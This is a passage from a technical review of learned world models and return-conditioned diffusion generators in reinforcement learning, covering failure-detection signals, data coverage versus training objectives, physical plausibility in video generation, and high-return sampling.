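Hansen and Wang propose three signals that need no labels and no further training. The tokenizer residual (the tokenizer is the encoder and decoder together) checks whether a predicted code $\hat z$ survives a round trip through a picture:

$$u_r = \|\hat z - \mathrm{Enc}(\mathrm{Dec}(\hat z))\|.$$

The code of a familiar scene should be almost unchanged after decoding and re-encoding. If the dynamics network has produced a half-formed object or a corrupted layout, the encoder tends to map the decoded picture to a different code, so the residual is large.

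Flow instability uses the way the network generates a code. It starts from random noise and refines it in $K$ = 8 small steps, making a new estimate $\hat x^{(k)}$ of the finished code at each one. The signal is the average movement of that estimate over the second half of the steps:

$$u_f = \frac{2}{K}\sum_{k=K/2+1}^{K} \|\hat x^{(k)} - \hat x^{(k-1)}\|.$$

The network's estimate settles early when the past frames and the action clearly determine what comes next, but keeps changing when they contain little information about it.

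For inter-seed variance, the program generates the next code $N$ times with the same past and action but different starting noise, and measures the spread around the mean $\bar z$:

$$u_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|\hat z_i - \bar z\|^2.$$

A wide spread suggests that longer rollouts from this point would diverge from one another. In an environment with real randomness, some of that spread would be correct.

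All three signals rise when a lot is moving on the screen, even if the prediction is good. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each signal by the scene motion $m$, the typical change in the code from one step to the next. A residual of 0.3 becomes 0.5 in a busy scene with motion 0.6, while a residual of 0.2 becomes 2 in an almost still scene with motion 0.1.

On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each corrected signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with ΔPSNR, so higher signal values went with worse rollouts. The scores below measure how well each signal detects failures. Each score is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher signal value than a randomly chosen success, and guessing would score 0.5.

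| Signal | Action ignored | Scene divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer residual, corrected | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability, corrected | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance, corrected | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

Scene motion alone detects divergence better than the tokenizer residual and almost as well as the other two signals. This may be partly an artefact of the measure. In a nearly still scene, the frozen frame is very hard to beat, so ΔPSNR is low, and the signals are high because they are divided by a small $m$. Stillness could produce some of the correlation even where the model is no more uncertain than usual. The signals have a clearer advantage over scene motion in detecting ignored actions.

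In the last two rows, distance to the nearest training examples, the table's most direct measure of coverage, detects failures less well than the model's own signals, and the number of frames per task is barely better than guessing. Hansen and Wang also map the tokenizer residual over four tasks and find it highest at the edges of the visited region, which fits their explanation. But these results are all correlations, and changing the data is a stronger test of what causes the failures.

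### Changing the data

Every training task has 260 episodes, but episode length varies from 25 to 1,000 steps. Sampling frames evenly therefore draws 26% of the training examples from the 20 longest tasks and only 0.7% from the 20 shortest. Hansen and Wang trained the tokenizer and the dynamics network for another 30,000 steps each, this time sampling evenly across tasks. On held-out trajectories from the 200 tasks, ΔPSNR rose by 0.88 decibels, or about 18% less squared error. Predictions became more sensitive to the action, and all three warning signals fell.

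The researchers also applied even sampling to one part at a time. Using it for the tokenizer improved reconstruction by 0.46 decibels but hardly changed sensitivity to the action. Using it for the dynamics network made the model more sensitive to the action and left reconstruction unchanged. Both parts received extra training in each case, so the sampling is a more likely cause of the gains than the additional steps. The architecture and the objective also stayed the same, which makes this the study's cleanest evidence that coverage affects false predictions. The comparison doesn't include planning scores, so it is unclear whether even sampling led to better decisions.

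Hansen and Wang collected new data for the ten unseen tasks and fine-tuned the model on it, along with data from ten familiar tasks. Each source supplied 50 trajectories per task. One source was curiosity-driven collection, which sends the agent where the model is most likely to be wrong. The program rolls out several action sequences in the model, scores each by the corrected tokenizer residual, and runs the highest-scoring one in the real simulator.

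They then used the fine-tuned models for planning. The planner draws 32 candidate action sequences, each 32 steps long, and scores them by the rewards the model predicts. It does this for three rounds, shifting its sampling toward the best sequences each time, and replans after 16 steps in the simulator. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Fine-tuning data | ΔPSNR, unseen tasks | Planning, unseen tasks | Planning, familiar tasks |
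|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 | 0.256 |
| Idle (no-op) actions | +0.66 | 0.163 | 0.316 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 | 0.286 |
| Curiosity-driven | +3.00 | 0.325 | 0.332 |
| Expert policy | +2.84 | 0.362 | 0.355 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 0.362 | 0.384 |
| All combined | +4.02 | 0.390 | 0.308 |

For comparison, taking random actions without a planner scored 0.118 on the unseen tasks and 0.083 on the familiar ones.

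Coverage explains the improvement in the pictures well, since the scenes were misread largely because their images were unfamiliar. Before fine-tuning, the tokenizer reconstructed the unseen tasks at only about 17 decibels, compared with 38 on familiar tasks. Fine-tuning on even 50 idle trajectories per task raised this to about 35. Fine-tuning only the dynamics network did much less. With random data, ΔPSNR was −11.29, compared with +2.66 when the tokenizer was fine-tuned too. Wan 2.1, an off-the-shelf tokenizer trained on a far larger dataset, reconstructed the same tasks at 36.6 decibels without any fine-tuning.

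On the unseen tasks, fine-tuning on idle and random data made the rollout images far more accurate but lowered the planning scores. Hansen and Wang explain that goal-directed tasks use a narrow part of the state and action space, so a planner benefits most from accuracy there. Random play may rarely reach that part. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly defines coverage by whether the data contains the state–action pairs on which future decisions will depend. By that standard, a narrow set of expert trajectories can provide better coverage than a broad set of random ones.

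That explains why random data helped less than expert data, but not obviously why it was worse than no new data. The untuned model's rollouts on these tasks had about 18 times the squared error of a frozen frame, so a planner that relied on them should have done badly. But the planner starts its search from the actions of a policy trained to copy the logged actions, and with only 32 candidates, the starting point matters a lot. If fine-tuning also trained that policy on idle or random actions, the planner would have started from worse actions even though the world model had improved. The published comparison doesn't separate the effect of changing the policy from that of changing the world model.

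Chance could also account for some of the differences, because each score averages only 30 episodes, three per task. If individual episode scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the difference between two independent averages is about 0.08, which is larger than the 0.049 gap between curiosity-driven data and no fine-tuning. Using the same tasks in both conditions would reduce that error somewhat. The 0.199 gap between expert and idle data is harder to attribute to chance. On familiar tasks, noise may also explain why combining all the data gave a lower score than expert or human data alone, and why idle data did better than random data.

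The experiment therefore gives good evidence that 50 trajectories per task can repair the model's pictures, but the evidence that curiosity-driven data improves planning is much weaker. Hansen and Wang caution that their results come from simulated tasks and a fairly small model, and may not hold for real robots or models with billions of parameters.

### Missing transitions that the data implies

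No log can cover every transition, so a useful world model has to predict some it has never seen, such as the corridor robot's move back from tile 8 to tile 7. A model that has seen the robot move forward from tile 7 to tile 8 can infer this move if it has learned that "back" undoes "forward". Detkov and Thomson tested whether models learn to make this kind of inference.

Their worlds are tables of states and actions. Most have 1,024 states, and every action leads from each state to exactly one next state. The state numbers are arbitrary, so a model can't rely on a shortcut such as "back subtracts one". Each world obeys a rule that is never stated directly in training. In an inverse world, one action undoes another. In a commutative world, two actions lead to the same place in either order. In a composition world, one action has the same effect as two others in sequence, just as "grandparent"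 means "parent of a parent". In a periodic world, repeating an action three, four or five times returns to the start. In a copy world, which is trivial, two actions always do the same thing.

In the main experiments, Detkov and Thomson removed 5% of the transitions, choosing only ones that follow logically from the rule and the remaining data. They then trained models on paths through the other 95%. For a path $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T$, the next-state objective minimises

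$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}),$$

and the compositional objective minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}).$$

The paths and correct answers are the same under both objectives. The only difference is that the compositional objective hides the intermediate states from the model's input. For a path from tile 4 forward to tile 5 and back again, the next-state objective includes tile 5 in the input for the second prediction, so the model needs only a memorised entry for "back from tile 5". Under the compositional objective, the input is "tile 4, forward, back", and the model has to work out the intermediate tile internally. Detkov and Thomson suggest that visible intermediate states encourage a model to solve each step locally, while hidden ones encourage it to combine steps.

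Models trained with the next-state objective learned the training transitions but did no better than chance on the missing ones, except in the copy world. This held for attention-based, recurrent and state-space networks. Models trained with the compositional objective on two-step paths averaged 96% accuracy on the missing transitions across the inverse, commutative and composition worlds.

Scaling up did not fix the next-state objective's failure on missing transitions. Experiments in the inverse world increased the network from 0.33 million to 5.6 million parameters, the world from 1,024 to 8,192 states, and the training from 15,000 to 300,000 steps. Every network trained with this objective scored 100% on the transitions it had seen and at most 0.4% on the missing ones. In the largest world, the same network scored 97% when trained with the compositional objective.

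When a model got a missing transition wrong, it often gave the outcome of a different action from the same state. With two actions and 1,024 states, a random guess would match the other action's outcome about once in a thousand attempts. Such copies made up 64% of the errors under the next-state objective and 36% under the compositional one, and in most worlds the compositional models also made far fewer errors. Under the next-state objective, copies made up 90% of the errors for the LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, and 58% for transformers.

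The false transition on tile 3 is a copy of this kind. The log contains only the outcome of pressing the button, and the model predicts the same outcome for driving forward. Both actions then have the same predicted value, so training on these predictions doesn't favor pressing, and if the policy drives forward in the real corridor, the door stays shut. Hansen and Wang's shuffling test could miss this error. Detkov and Thomson's models used the action correctly in every transition they were trained on, so shuffling the actions in ordinary data would greatly increase their prediction error and make them look properly sensitive to actions.

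One experiment, in a composition world, varied both the training objective and the number of training transitions that demonstrated the rule. Under the compositional objective, accuracy on the missing transitions rose from 2% with 31 examples to 24% with 256 and 93% with 922. Under the next-state objective, more examples did not help. High accuracy in this world required both a suitable objective and enough data.

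The benefit also depends on the kind of rule. Neither objective worked in the periodic worlds, even when the training paths were long enough to contain a complete cycle. Both had trouble when a question had several correct answers. In an artificial family tree where each parent has one child, the compositional model correctly reversed 99% of the missing parent–child relations. When each parent had a 10% chance of a second child, accuracy fell to 63%, and it was close to zero when the chance was above 75%.

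Some missing transitions can be derived only from other missing transitions. With two-step training paths, accuracy in a commutative world was 95% for transitions that follow directly from the data, 49% for those that need one intermediate result, and 15% for those that need another round of inference. Training on four-step paths raised the 49% to 95%.

Learning the rule also took much longer than learning the data. In the inverse world, a transformer trained with the compositional objective learned every training transition within 1,200 steps but needed about 16,000 to predict half of the missing ones correctly. A developer who stopped when the training error reached zero would have stopped far too early.

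Detkov and Thomson found the same pattern with images from AI2-THOR, a simulated 3D environment in which an agent steps left, right, forward or back. With intermediate images visible, the model was right for 50% of missing inverse transitions and 51% of commutative ones, compared with 41% and 44% for simply shifting the pixels of the previous image. With intermediate images hidden, the model was right for 83% and 93%. When the task was to predict the state instead of the image, which removes most visual clues, the next-state model fell to chance and the compositional one scored 94% and 98%.

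The rules hold only about 80% of the time in this environment, because the agent sometimes bumps into things. The researchers took their test transitions from places where no collisions occur, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model applies a usually correct rule where it fails. That kind of error led the corridor model to predict movement through a closed door. A compositional objective that strengthens the rule "forward then back returns to the start" could produce more such errors near obstacles.

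### Physical laws in generated video

A version of this dispute came up earlier in research on video generators. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, asked whether a generator can learn physical laws from video alone. They simulated simple two-dimensional scenes of balls moving at constant speed, colliding or falling, and trained models from scratch on up to 3 million videos. Given the first three frames of a video, the models generated the rest.

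For a ball moving at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters had a velocity error of 0.012 when the ball's size and speed lay within the training range. This was close to the 0.010 that the measurement introduced. Outside that range the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. Neither more data nor a larger model reliably reduced it. A medium-sized model had out-of-range errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 when trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos.

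Other experiments suggested that the models imitated similar training examples. In one, the training balls were all either slow or fast. When shown a ball of medium speed, the model tended to speed it up or slow it down until it resembled one of the two groups, violating the law of inertia. When the researchers narrowed the gap between the groups, most of the predictions became correct. In collisions, errors were small for unseen combinations of speeds that lay between training examples but large for combinations outside them.

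Another model had learned only from fast balls, with half the videos mirrored so that balls moved in both directions. Given a slow ball moving right, it sometimes generated a ball that turned around. Kang and colleagues suggest that the closest match in the training data was a video of a ball moving left. When they trained a model on red balls and blue squares and then showed it a blue ball, the ball became a square. This happened in all 1,400 tests of that kind. Across several such pairings, the models matched colour first, then size, then velocity and finally shape.

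Training on more combinations helped. In scenes with several kinds of falling and colliding objects, human judges found physical errors in 67% of the videos with new object combinations when the model had trained on 6 combinations, 18% when it had trained on 30, and 10% with 60. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so the drop may not be due to variety alone. But the error rate for combinations the model had trained on was never above 3%, which suggests that the missing combinations had been the problem.

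Other errors came from limited image resolution. If a ball and a gap differ in width by about a pixel, the image doesn't show whether the ball fits through, and more such videos wouldn't make it clearer. *Towards Safe World Models* likewise distinguishes errors caused by poor data coverage from those that occur even when the data is adequate.

*PhysWeep* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) complicates the idea that generators copy their nearest training example. It tested three existing video generators by requesting motion with particular physical constants, such as the strength of gravity, and measuring the values in the resulting videos. In two of the generators, the value hardly depended on the request and depended mainly on the random seed, which sets the starting noise. One seed consistently gave one wrong value for gravity, and another seed gave a different one. Neither copying the nearest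 familiar value nor falling back on a single default would produce this pattern. The simple synthetic scenes were far from the generators' training data, which may have made the requests harder to follow. If a world model made this kind of error, no single rollout would reveal it, because the motion is smooth and consistent. Comparing rollouts from several seeds, as Hansen and Wang's variance signal does, would expose it.

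*PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested ten image-to-video models in scenes where several objects interact. Gravity in the videos had almost no relation to the gravity specified in the prompt. Rank correlations between the two ranged from −0.13 to +0.16, compared with +0.77 for correct simulations measured the same way. When prompted for the Moon's gravity (about 1.6 m/s²), the model with the smallest gravity error generated motion that fitted 11.8 m/s².

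Repeating the first frame scored higher on PSNR than all ten models. The model with the best PSNR generated almost no motion and had the largest gravity error. These results are a reason for caution about Hansen and Wang's main measure of rollout quality, which also depends on PSNR.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on simulated videos with controlled variations in gravity, friction and speed. This reduced its errors, even for kinds of interaction missing from the fine-tuning data. Further training with a separate encoder for the numerical values of these quantities reduced the errors again, so the way the model received those values may have helped too. The model's structure may also matter. *Render, Don't Decode* (2026) reports that a world model that represents scenes as network weights followed the correct paths in Kang and colleagues' test scenes, with ball sizes and speeds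 outside the training range.

### Coverage or the training objective?

Hansen and Wang changed the data and kept the objective fixed, while Detkov and Thomson did the reverse. Their results are compatible, because the number of false transitions depends both on how often a policy leaves the data and on how often the model is wrong when it does. Let $q$ be the share of imagined steps that the log doesn't cover, and let $e_u$ and $e_c$ be the model's error rates on uncovered and covered steps. The share of false transitions is then

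$$q\,e_u + (1-q)\,e_c.$$

Better coverage reduces $q$, and a better objective can reduce $e_u$. Suppose that 5% of steps are uncovered and that the model makes no errors on the rest. With the next-state objective in an inverse world, $e_u$ is close to 1, so about 5% of steps are false. If errors are independent, only 8% of 50-step rollouts contain no false steps. Collecting enough data to halve $q$ raises that share to 28%. Keeping the original data and switching to the compositional objective, with $e_u$ at 4%, raises it to 90%. In a periodic world, only more data would help.

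The strongest evidence that data coverage matters comes from cases where the model has to recognise something new. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar images fixed most of the tokenizer's errors, and training on more object combinations made predictions for new combinations much more reliable. The role of the training objective is clearest when familiar states and actions are paired in a new way and a simple rule determines the answer. Hansen and Wang's claim that false predictions are "inherently a data coverage issue" goes further than their experiments support, because they never varied the objective. Their dynamics network also receives earlier frames as input, which resembles the next-state objective, so a different objective might have prevented some of the failures they attribute to missing data.

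Neither study provides much evidence about values beyond the training range. Detkov and Thomson's missing transitions involve states and actions that appeared separately in training, whereas Kang and colleagues' fastest balls were faster than any in training. Kang and colleagues' models also don't clearly fit either objective, since they generate all of a video's frames together and take no actions as input.

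Neither study trained a policy on imagined rollouts. Hansen and Wang measured planning and Detkov and Thomson measured prediction accuracy, so the effect of their remedies on a policy that learns to exploit the model's errors is unknown. A direct test would train video world models on the same logs with both objectives, at several levels of coverage and in environments whose rules have exceptions. It would then train a policy in each model and compare their returns in the real environment.

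## What happens when the generator is asked for higher rewards

A log of real experience often contains mostly mediocre behaviour, and a generator that imitates it accurately produces mostly mediocre behaviour too. Some generators therefore take a target return as an extra input and produce trajectories that should earn about that much. A higher target moves the samples toward better behaviour, but also away from the log and into regions where the generator has no data to correct its errors.

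### Generating trajectories to a target

Many of these systems use a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into data by removing the noise in small steps.

1. Label the log. A program computes the discounted return of each logged trajectory. If only part of the data has rewards, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization*, fit a reward model to that part and use it to label the rest.
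2. Add noise. The program corrupts each trajectory with a random amount of noise, from almost none to so much that nothing of the original remains.
3. Train the network to predict the added noise from the noisy trajectory, the noise level and the return label. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion World Model*, and Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *GTA*, replace the label with a blank in a quarter of the examples, so the same network also learns to generate without a target.
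4. Generate. The sampler starts from pure noise, sets the label to the target return and removes the predicted noise step by step.

Write τ for a trajectory and $y$ for its return. By Bayes' rule, the distribution that the sampler approximates is

$$p(\tau \mid y) = \frac{p(\tau)\,p(y \mid \tau)}{p(y)}.$$

The factor $p(\tau)$ is high for trajectories that resemble the log, and $p(y \mid \tau)$ is high for those that are likely to earn $y$. Many trajectories score well on both when $y$ is an ordinary return, but when $y$ is unusually high, trajectories that score well on one factor tend to score poorly on the other, so the samples trade some resemblance to the log for a better chance of earning $y$.

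A setting called guidance strength shifts that compromise. At each step the sampler predicts the noise twice, once with the target and once with the blank label, and combines the two predictions:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \omega\,\varepsilon_\theta(\tau_k, k, y) + (1-\omega)\,\varepsilon_\theta(\tau_k, k, \varnothing),$$

where $\tau_k$ is the partly noisy trajectory at step $k$. At ω = 1 the blank-label prediction drops out. Above 1, the sampler exaggerates whatever difference the target makes, which is roughly equivalent to raising $p(y \mid \tau)$ to the power ω. Lee and colleagues write the formula slightly differently, and their setting corresponds to ω = 3.

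A user can enter a return higher than any in the log. The network will still produce a trajectory, but its training data included no examples of trajectories with returns that high.

### A worked example

Suppose that a trajectory consists of a single action, a number $a$, and that the logged actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model has learned from these actions that the return is $a$ plus random noise with standard deviation 1. This is true up to $a = 2$. Beyond that, the real return is $a - (a-2)^2$, which peaks at $a = 2.5$ and then falls. Only 2.3% of the logged actions lie above 2, and most of those only slightly, so the log contains little evidence of this change.

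Bayes' rule gives

$$p(a \mid y) \propto e^{-a^2/2}\,e^{-(y-a)^2/2},$$

which is a normal distribution with mean $y/2$ and variance 1/2. The action rises by only half as much as the target because, according to the model, a high return is partly due to a good action and partly to good luck.

| Target return | Mean action | True return of the mean action | Average true return of the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
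| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1.51 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | −0.50 |

As the requested reward increases, the generated actions become more extreme at a constant rate, but the true return rises, peaks and then falls. The last column is lower because the samples vary around the mean, and the return lost when an action overshoots the mean is greater than the return gained when one undershoots it by the same amount.

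If $a$ cannot exceed 2.5, every target from 5 upward gives a return of 2.25 at the mean action, so the return plateaus instead of falling. With a cap at 3.5, the return would also plateau, but only after climbing to 2.25 and falling to 1.25, so a plateau doesn't mean that the cap is in the best place.

Stronger guidance has much the same effect as a higher target. If the sampler raises $p(y \mid a)$ to the power ω, the mean action becomes $\omega y/(1+\omega)$. For a target of 4, the mean action is 2 at ω = 1, 2.5 at ω = 5/3 and 3 at ω = 3. The same target that was too low at ω = 1 puts the mean action past the peak at ω = 3. Results for a particular target therefore don't carry over to a system with a different guidance strength.

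### Plans and training data

One of the two common ways to use the samples is as plans. Decision Diffuser, which Li and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both tested, generates a sequence of future states with a high return, and a second network infers the action that would lead from the current state to the next one in the sequence. If the planned next state is impossible, this network still outputs an action, probably a poor one.

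The other use of the generator is to produce training data. A policy learns from the samples through value estimates or imitation, then runs without the generator, which is faster. Ding and colleagues measured an average of 1.6 seconds per test episode for their trained policies and 7.5 seconds for Decision Diffuser. But the policy can also learn errors in the samples.

Selecting for high returns can make training data false even if the generator has learned the environment perfectly. By Bayes' rule, the next state in a return-conditioned sample follows

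$$p(s' \mid s,a,y) \propto p(s' \mid s,a)\,p(y \mid s,a,s'),$$

so outcomes that lead to the target return become more common than they are in reality. Suppose that one action pays 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, while a safe action always pays 6. The gamble is worth 5. With a target of 10, every generated example of it pays 10, and a learner that takes these samples at face value will prefer the gamble. As with the corridor model's missing wheel slips, checking samples one at a time would find nothing wrong, and a larger log wouldn't help either. The simulated walking and running tasks below have deterministic physics, so they barely test for this problem.

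### The fall in Hopper

Li and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2024 that a target return can be too high. They ran Decision Diffuser on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns rewards for moving forward, using a log that mixes expert and mediocre behaviour. They raised the target and averaged the real return over ten episodes at each setting. The real return fell once the target passed 320. They give the theoretical maximum as 400 and note that the log therefore contains no trajectory with a higher return.

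The best logged return in Hopper may have been lower than 400. Ding and colleagues, whose code draws heavily on Decision Diffuser's, also divide Hopper's discounted returns by 400, and they describe their scaling constants as hand-selected. Their targets for the same log were 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, or 280, 320 and 360 before division. They report that, across their nine tasks, the best logged return was usually below the targets that worked well. If the two studies use the same scale, the fall that starts at 320 may have begun near or above the best logged return, rather than well below it.

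This experiment used the samples as plans, so it shows that setting the target too high leads to worse actions, but not how such samples affect a policy trained on them.

### Reward signal against distribution shift

Li and colleagues also analysed the trade-off mathematically. They assume that realistic data occupy only a $d$-dimensional part of a much larger space with $D$ dimensions, and that anything outside that part earns a penalty. If $y$ is the target and $f(x)$ the true reward of a sample $x$, the average shortfall has the bound

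$$y - \mathbb{E}[f(x)] \le E_{\text{reward}} + E_{\text{on}} + E_{\text{off}}.$$

The first term is the reward model's error on samples corresponding to the target. The second is the generator's error within the realistic region, and the third is the penalty for leaving that region. A higher target directly raises the left side and can also increase all three terms.

For a linear reward, and if the model knows how the underlying variables vary, the second term grows in proportion to

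$$y \cdot \max(y, d) \cdot n^{-1/6},$$

where $n$ is the number of unlabelled examples. Up to $y = d$ the growth is linear. Beyond that, the data cover the requested region poorly, and the error grows with the square of the target.

As an example with $d$ = 16 and the other two terms ignored, suppose the data make the second term equal to $0.02\,y\max(y,16)$. The guaranteed reward is then 6.8 at a target of 10 and 10.9 at 16. It peaks at 12.5 for a target of 25, then falls to 8 at 40 and 0 at 50. Halving the error would move the best target to 50, but that takes 64 times as much data because of the exponent of 1/6. The real reward could keep rising after the guaranteed reward starts to fall.

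Li and colleagues tested the trade-off on synthetic data with $D$ = 64 and $d$ = 16. At low targets, the average true reward rose almost in step with the target. At higher targets it fell, and the samples moved further from the logged data and further outside the realistic region. The rewards also varied more, so a single sample was a less reliable guide to the rewards that target would produce.

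A second test used an image generator, Stable Diffusion, and measured predicted and true reward separately. The true reward was the output of a fixed network that happened to prefer colourful scenes. Li and colleagues trained another network, μ, to predict it from noisy labels, and steered each sampling step by

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\bigl(y-\mu(x)\bigr)\,\nabla\mu(x).$$

Here $1/\sigma^2$ sets the guidance strength. Strength and target partly substitute for each other because both multiply the same gradient in the formula. The experiment used five values of each, with 100 images per combination. Higher targets raised the predicted reward but widened the gap between predicted and true reward, and very high ones visibly damaged the images. The generator had moved toward images whose reward the network overestimated, so choosing the target by predicted reward would have set it too high.

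### Training policies on the samples

Ding and colleagues trained policies on return-conditioned samples. Their diffusion world model takes the current state, an action and a target return, and generates the next seven states and the rewards along the way in one go. The value target for the starting state and action is

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h \hat r_{t+h} + \gamma^H Q(\hat s_{t+H}, \pi(\hat s_{t+H})),$$

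which adds up the generated rewards for $H$ steps and uses the current value estimate for everything after that.

In an ordinary imagined rollout, the policy π chooses every action, so it can learn actions that lead the model into errors. In this method, π is used only at the last generated state, so it can't influence the generated sequence. The pressure toward high rewards comes mainly from the target, which the researcher sets.

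Generating the whole sequence at once also prevents errors from feeding back into later predictions. On one walking task, the squared error of a conventional one-step model grew from 0.04 at the second step to 1.49 at the eighth, while the diffusion model's grew from 0.11 to 0.51. The diffusion model was more accurate only from the fifth step onward.

The experiments used nine logs from D4RL, a standard benchmark. They cover Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the running HalfCheetah. A "medium" log comes from a partly trained policy, a "medium-replay" log from that policy's training history, and a "medium-expert" log from a mixture of partly trained and expert behaviour. Ding and colleagues trained the policies with TD3+BC, which maximises estimated value but penalises actions that differ from the logged ones. They tried three targets for each log and four values of $H$. The scores below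 are averages over the four values of $H$, where 1 is expert performance.

| Log | Targets | Score at lowest target | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Walker2d, medium | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
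| Walker2d, medium-expert | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The targets and scores are on different scales, so a score of 0.43 at a target of 0.4 does not mean that the policy beat its target.

Most rows are flat or too noisy to interpret. The clearest falls are in the first two HalfCheetah logs. These falls are small, but the scores fall in the same order at all four values of $H$, and the spread across training runs is only 0.01 to 0.03. The rise in Hopper medium-replay is larger but less certain, because its spread is as high as 0.18 and the score falls from 0.40 to 0.25 at $H$ = 1.

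The three targets also span a narrow range and are mostly high, so the table may leave out the part of the curve where performance rises. Targets moderately above the logged range don't always increase prediction error. In a separate test, the model predicted logged trajectories more accurately with such targets than with targets inside the range.

Results from a second learning method, IQL, give some support for the fall in Hopper. On the medium-expert log, IQL's average scores at targets of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 were 0.69, 0.65 and 0.55. The larger drop comes after 0.8, which corresponds to the target of 320 where Li and colleagues saw returns start to fall. The spread is around 0.2, so this could be a coincidence.

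Ding and colleagues' main score for TD3+BC, 0.68, is based on the best of the 12 settings for each log. The average over all 12 is 0.61, still well above the 0.37 that the same learner scored with a one-step model, which suggests that the advantage over one-step models doesn't come only from picking the best setting. But TD3+BC trained on the log with no model scored 0.69. The generated data helped IQL slightly, raising its score from 0.60 to 0.64. Picking the best target required running the policies in the real environment, as picking the best temperature did for Ha and Schmidhuber.

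### Asking for a little more than each trajectory earned

GTA, Lee and colleagues' method, sets a separate target return for each sample. It adds only part of the noise to a logged trajectory, then removes it with a target of α times that trajectory's own return. With α = 1.3, a trajectory that earned 100 gets a target of 130, and one that earned 300 gets 390. The larger the fraction of noise, μ, the less of the original trajectory remains. A learner then trains on the new trajectories.

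Because the tasks run in a simulator, Lee and colleagues could check the samples against the real dynamics. They used three measures:

- Novelty is the average squared distance from a generated state and action to the nearest pair in the log.
- Dynamics error is the average squared distance between the generated next state and the one that the simulator produces from the same state and action.
- True reward is what the simulator pays for the generated state and action.

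Novelty is the closest of these metrics to a measure of aggressiveness, but it measures only how far a sample is from the logged data, so it can't be used to tell dangerous actions from merely unusual ones. Dynamics error measures the size of the violations, but the average could be small even if a few transitions are badly wrong.

On the HalfCheetah medium log, Lee and colleagues compared three ways of generating samples. The dynamics errors are in hundredths.

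| Target | Novelty | Dynamics error | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log itself | – | 0.00 | 4.77 |
| None | 1.42 | 0.91 | 4.84 |
| One fixed high return | 1.41 | 4.88 | 4.89 |
| α times each trajectory's own return | 1.58 | 0.85 | 6.08 |

The fixed target made the samples more than five times as inaccurate and raised the true reward by only 1% over samples with no target. Targets scaled to each trajectory raised the true reward by 27% over the log, with about the same error as using no target. Lee and colleagues explain that a fixed target can conflict with what remains of a partly noised trajectory. If what remains shows a slow runner, a target that only a sprinter could reach forces the sampler to produce an invalid sequence.

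The most novel samples had the lowest error, so distance from the logged data didn't determine how false the samples were. How far each target exceeded the original trajectory's return seems to have mattered more in this comparison.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues multiplied every logged reward by 1.3 and forced the generator to reproduce the scaled rewards, instead of raising the target for the whole trajectory. Dynamics error rose from 0.92 to 8.51, and true reward fell from 6.54 to 6.26. The trained policy's score fell from 60.3 to 50.7 in Hopper, on a scale where 100 is expert performance, and hardly changed in Walker2d.

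### From better samples to better policies

Higher-quality samples did not always improve the policy equally. The next table compares GTA with SynthER, an earlier method that generates single transitions without a target. Each cell gives SynthER's figure first and GTA's second, and the policy scores come from TD3+BC.

| Log | Novelty | Dynamics error | True reward | Policy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
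| HalfCheetah, medium | 1.41 / 1.58 | 0.73 / 0.85 | 4.78 / 6.08 | 49.2 / 57.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 1.22 / 1.30 | 0.91 / 0.79 | 7.70 / 10.07 | 85.5 / 93.1 |
| Hopper, medium | 1.37 / 2.05 | 1.56 / 0.08 | 3.10 / 3.28 | 63.7 / 69.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 1.46 / 1.79 | 0.76 / 0.08 | 3.35 / 3.87 | 99.0 / 110.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 1.26 / 1.31 | 2.09 / 2.98 | 3.40 / 3.51 | 85.4 / 86.7 |
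| Walker2d, medium-expert | 1.18 / 1.30 | 1.73 / 3.49 | 4.17 / 4.81 | 110.0 / 110.9 |

In Walker2d medium-expert, GTA's samples had 15% more true reward and twice the dynamics error, and the policy's score barely changed. The score was already above expert level, so it had little room to improve. Part of the Walker2d error may come from the measurement. A third method, which only adds tiny amounts of noise to logged states, had an error of 1.63 on the same log, compared with 0.00 in HalfCheetah.

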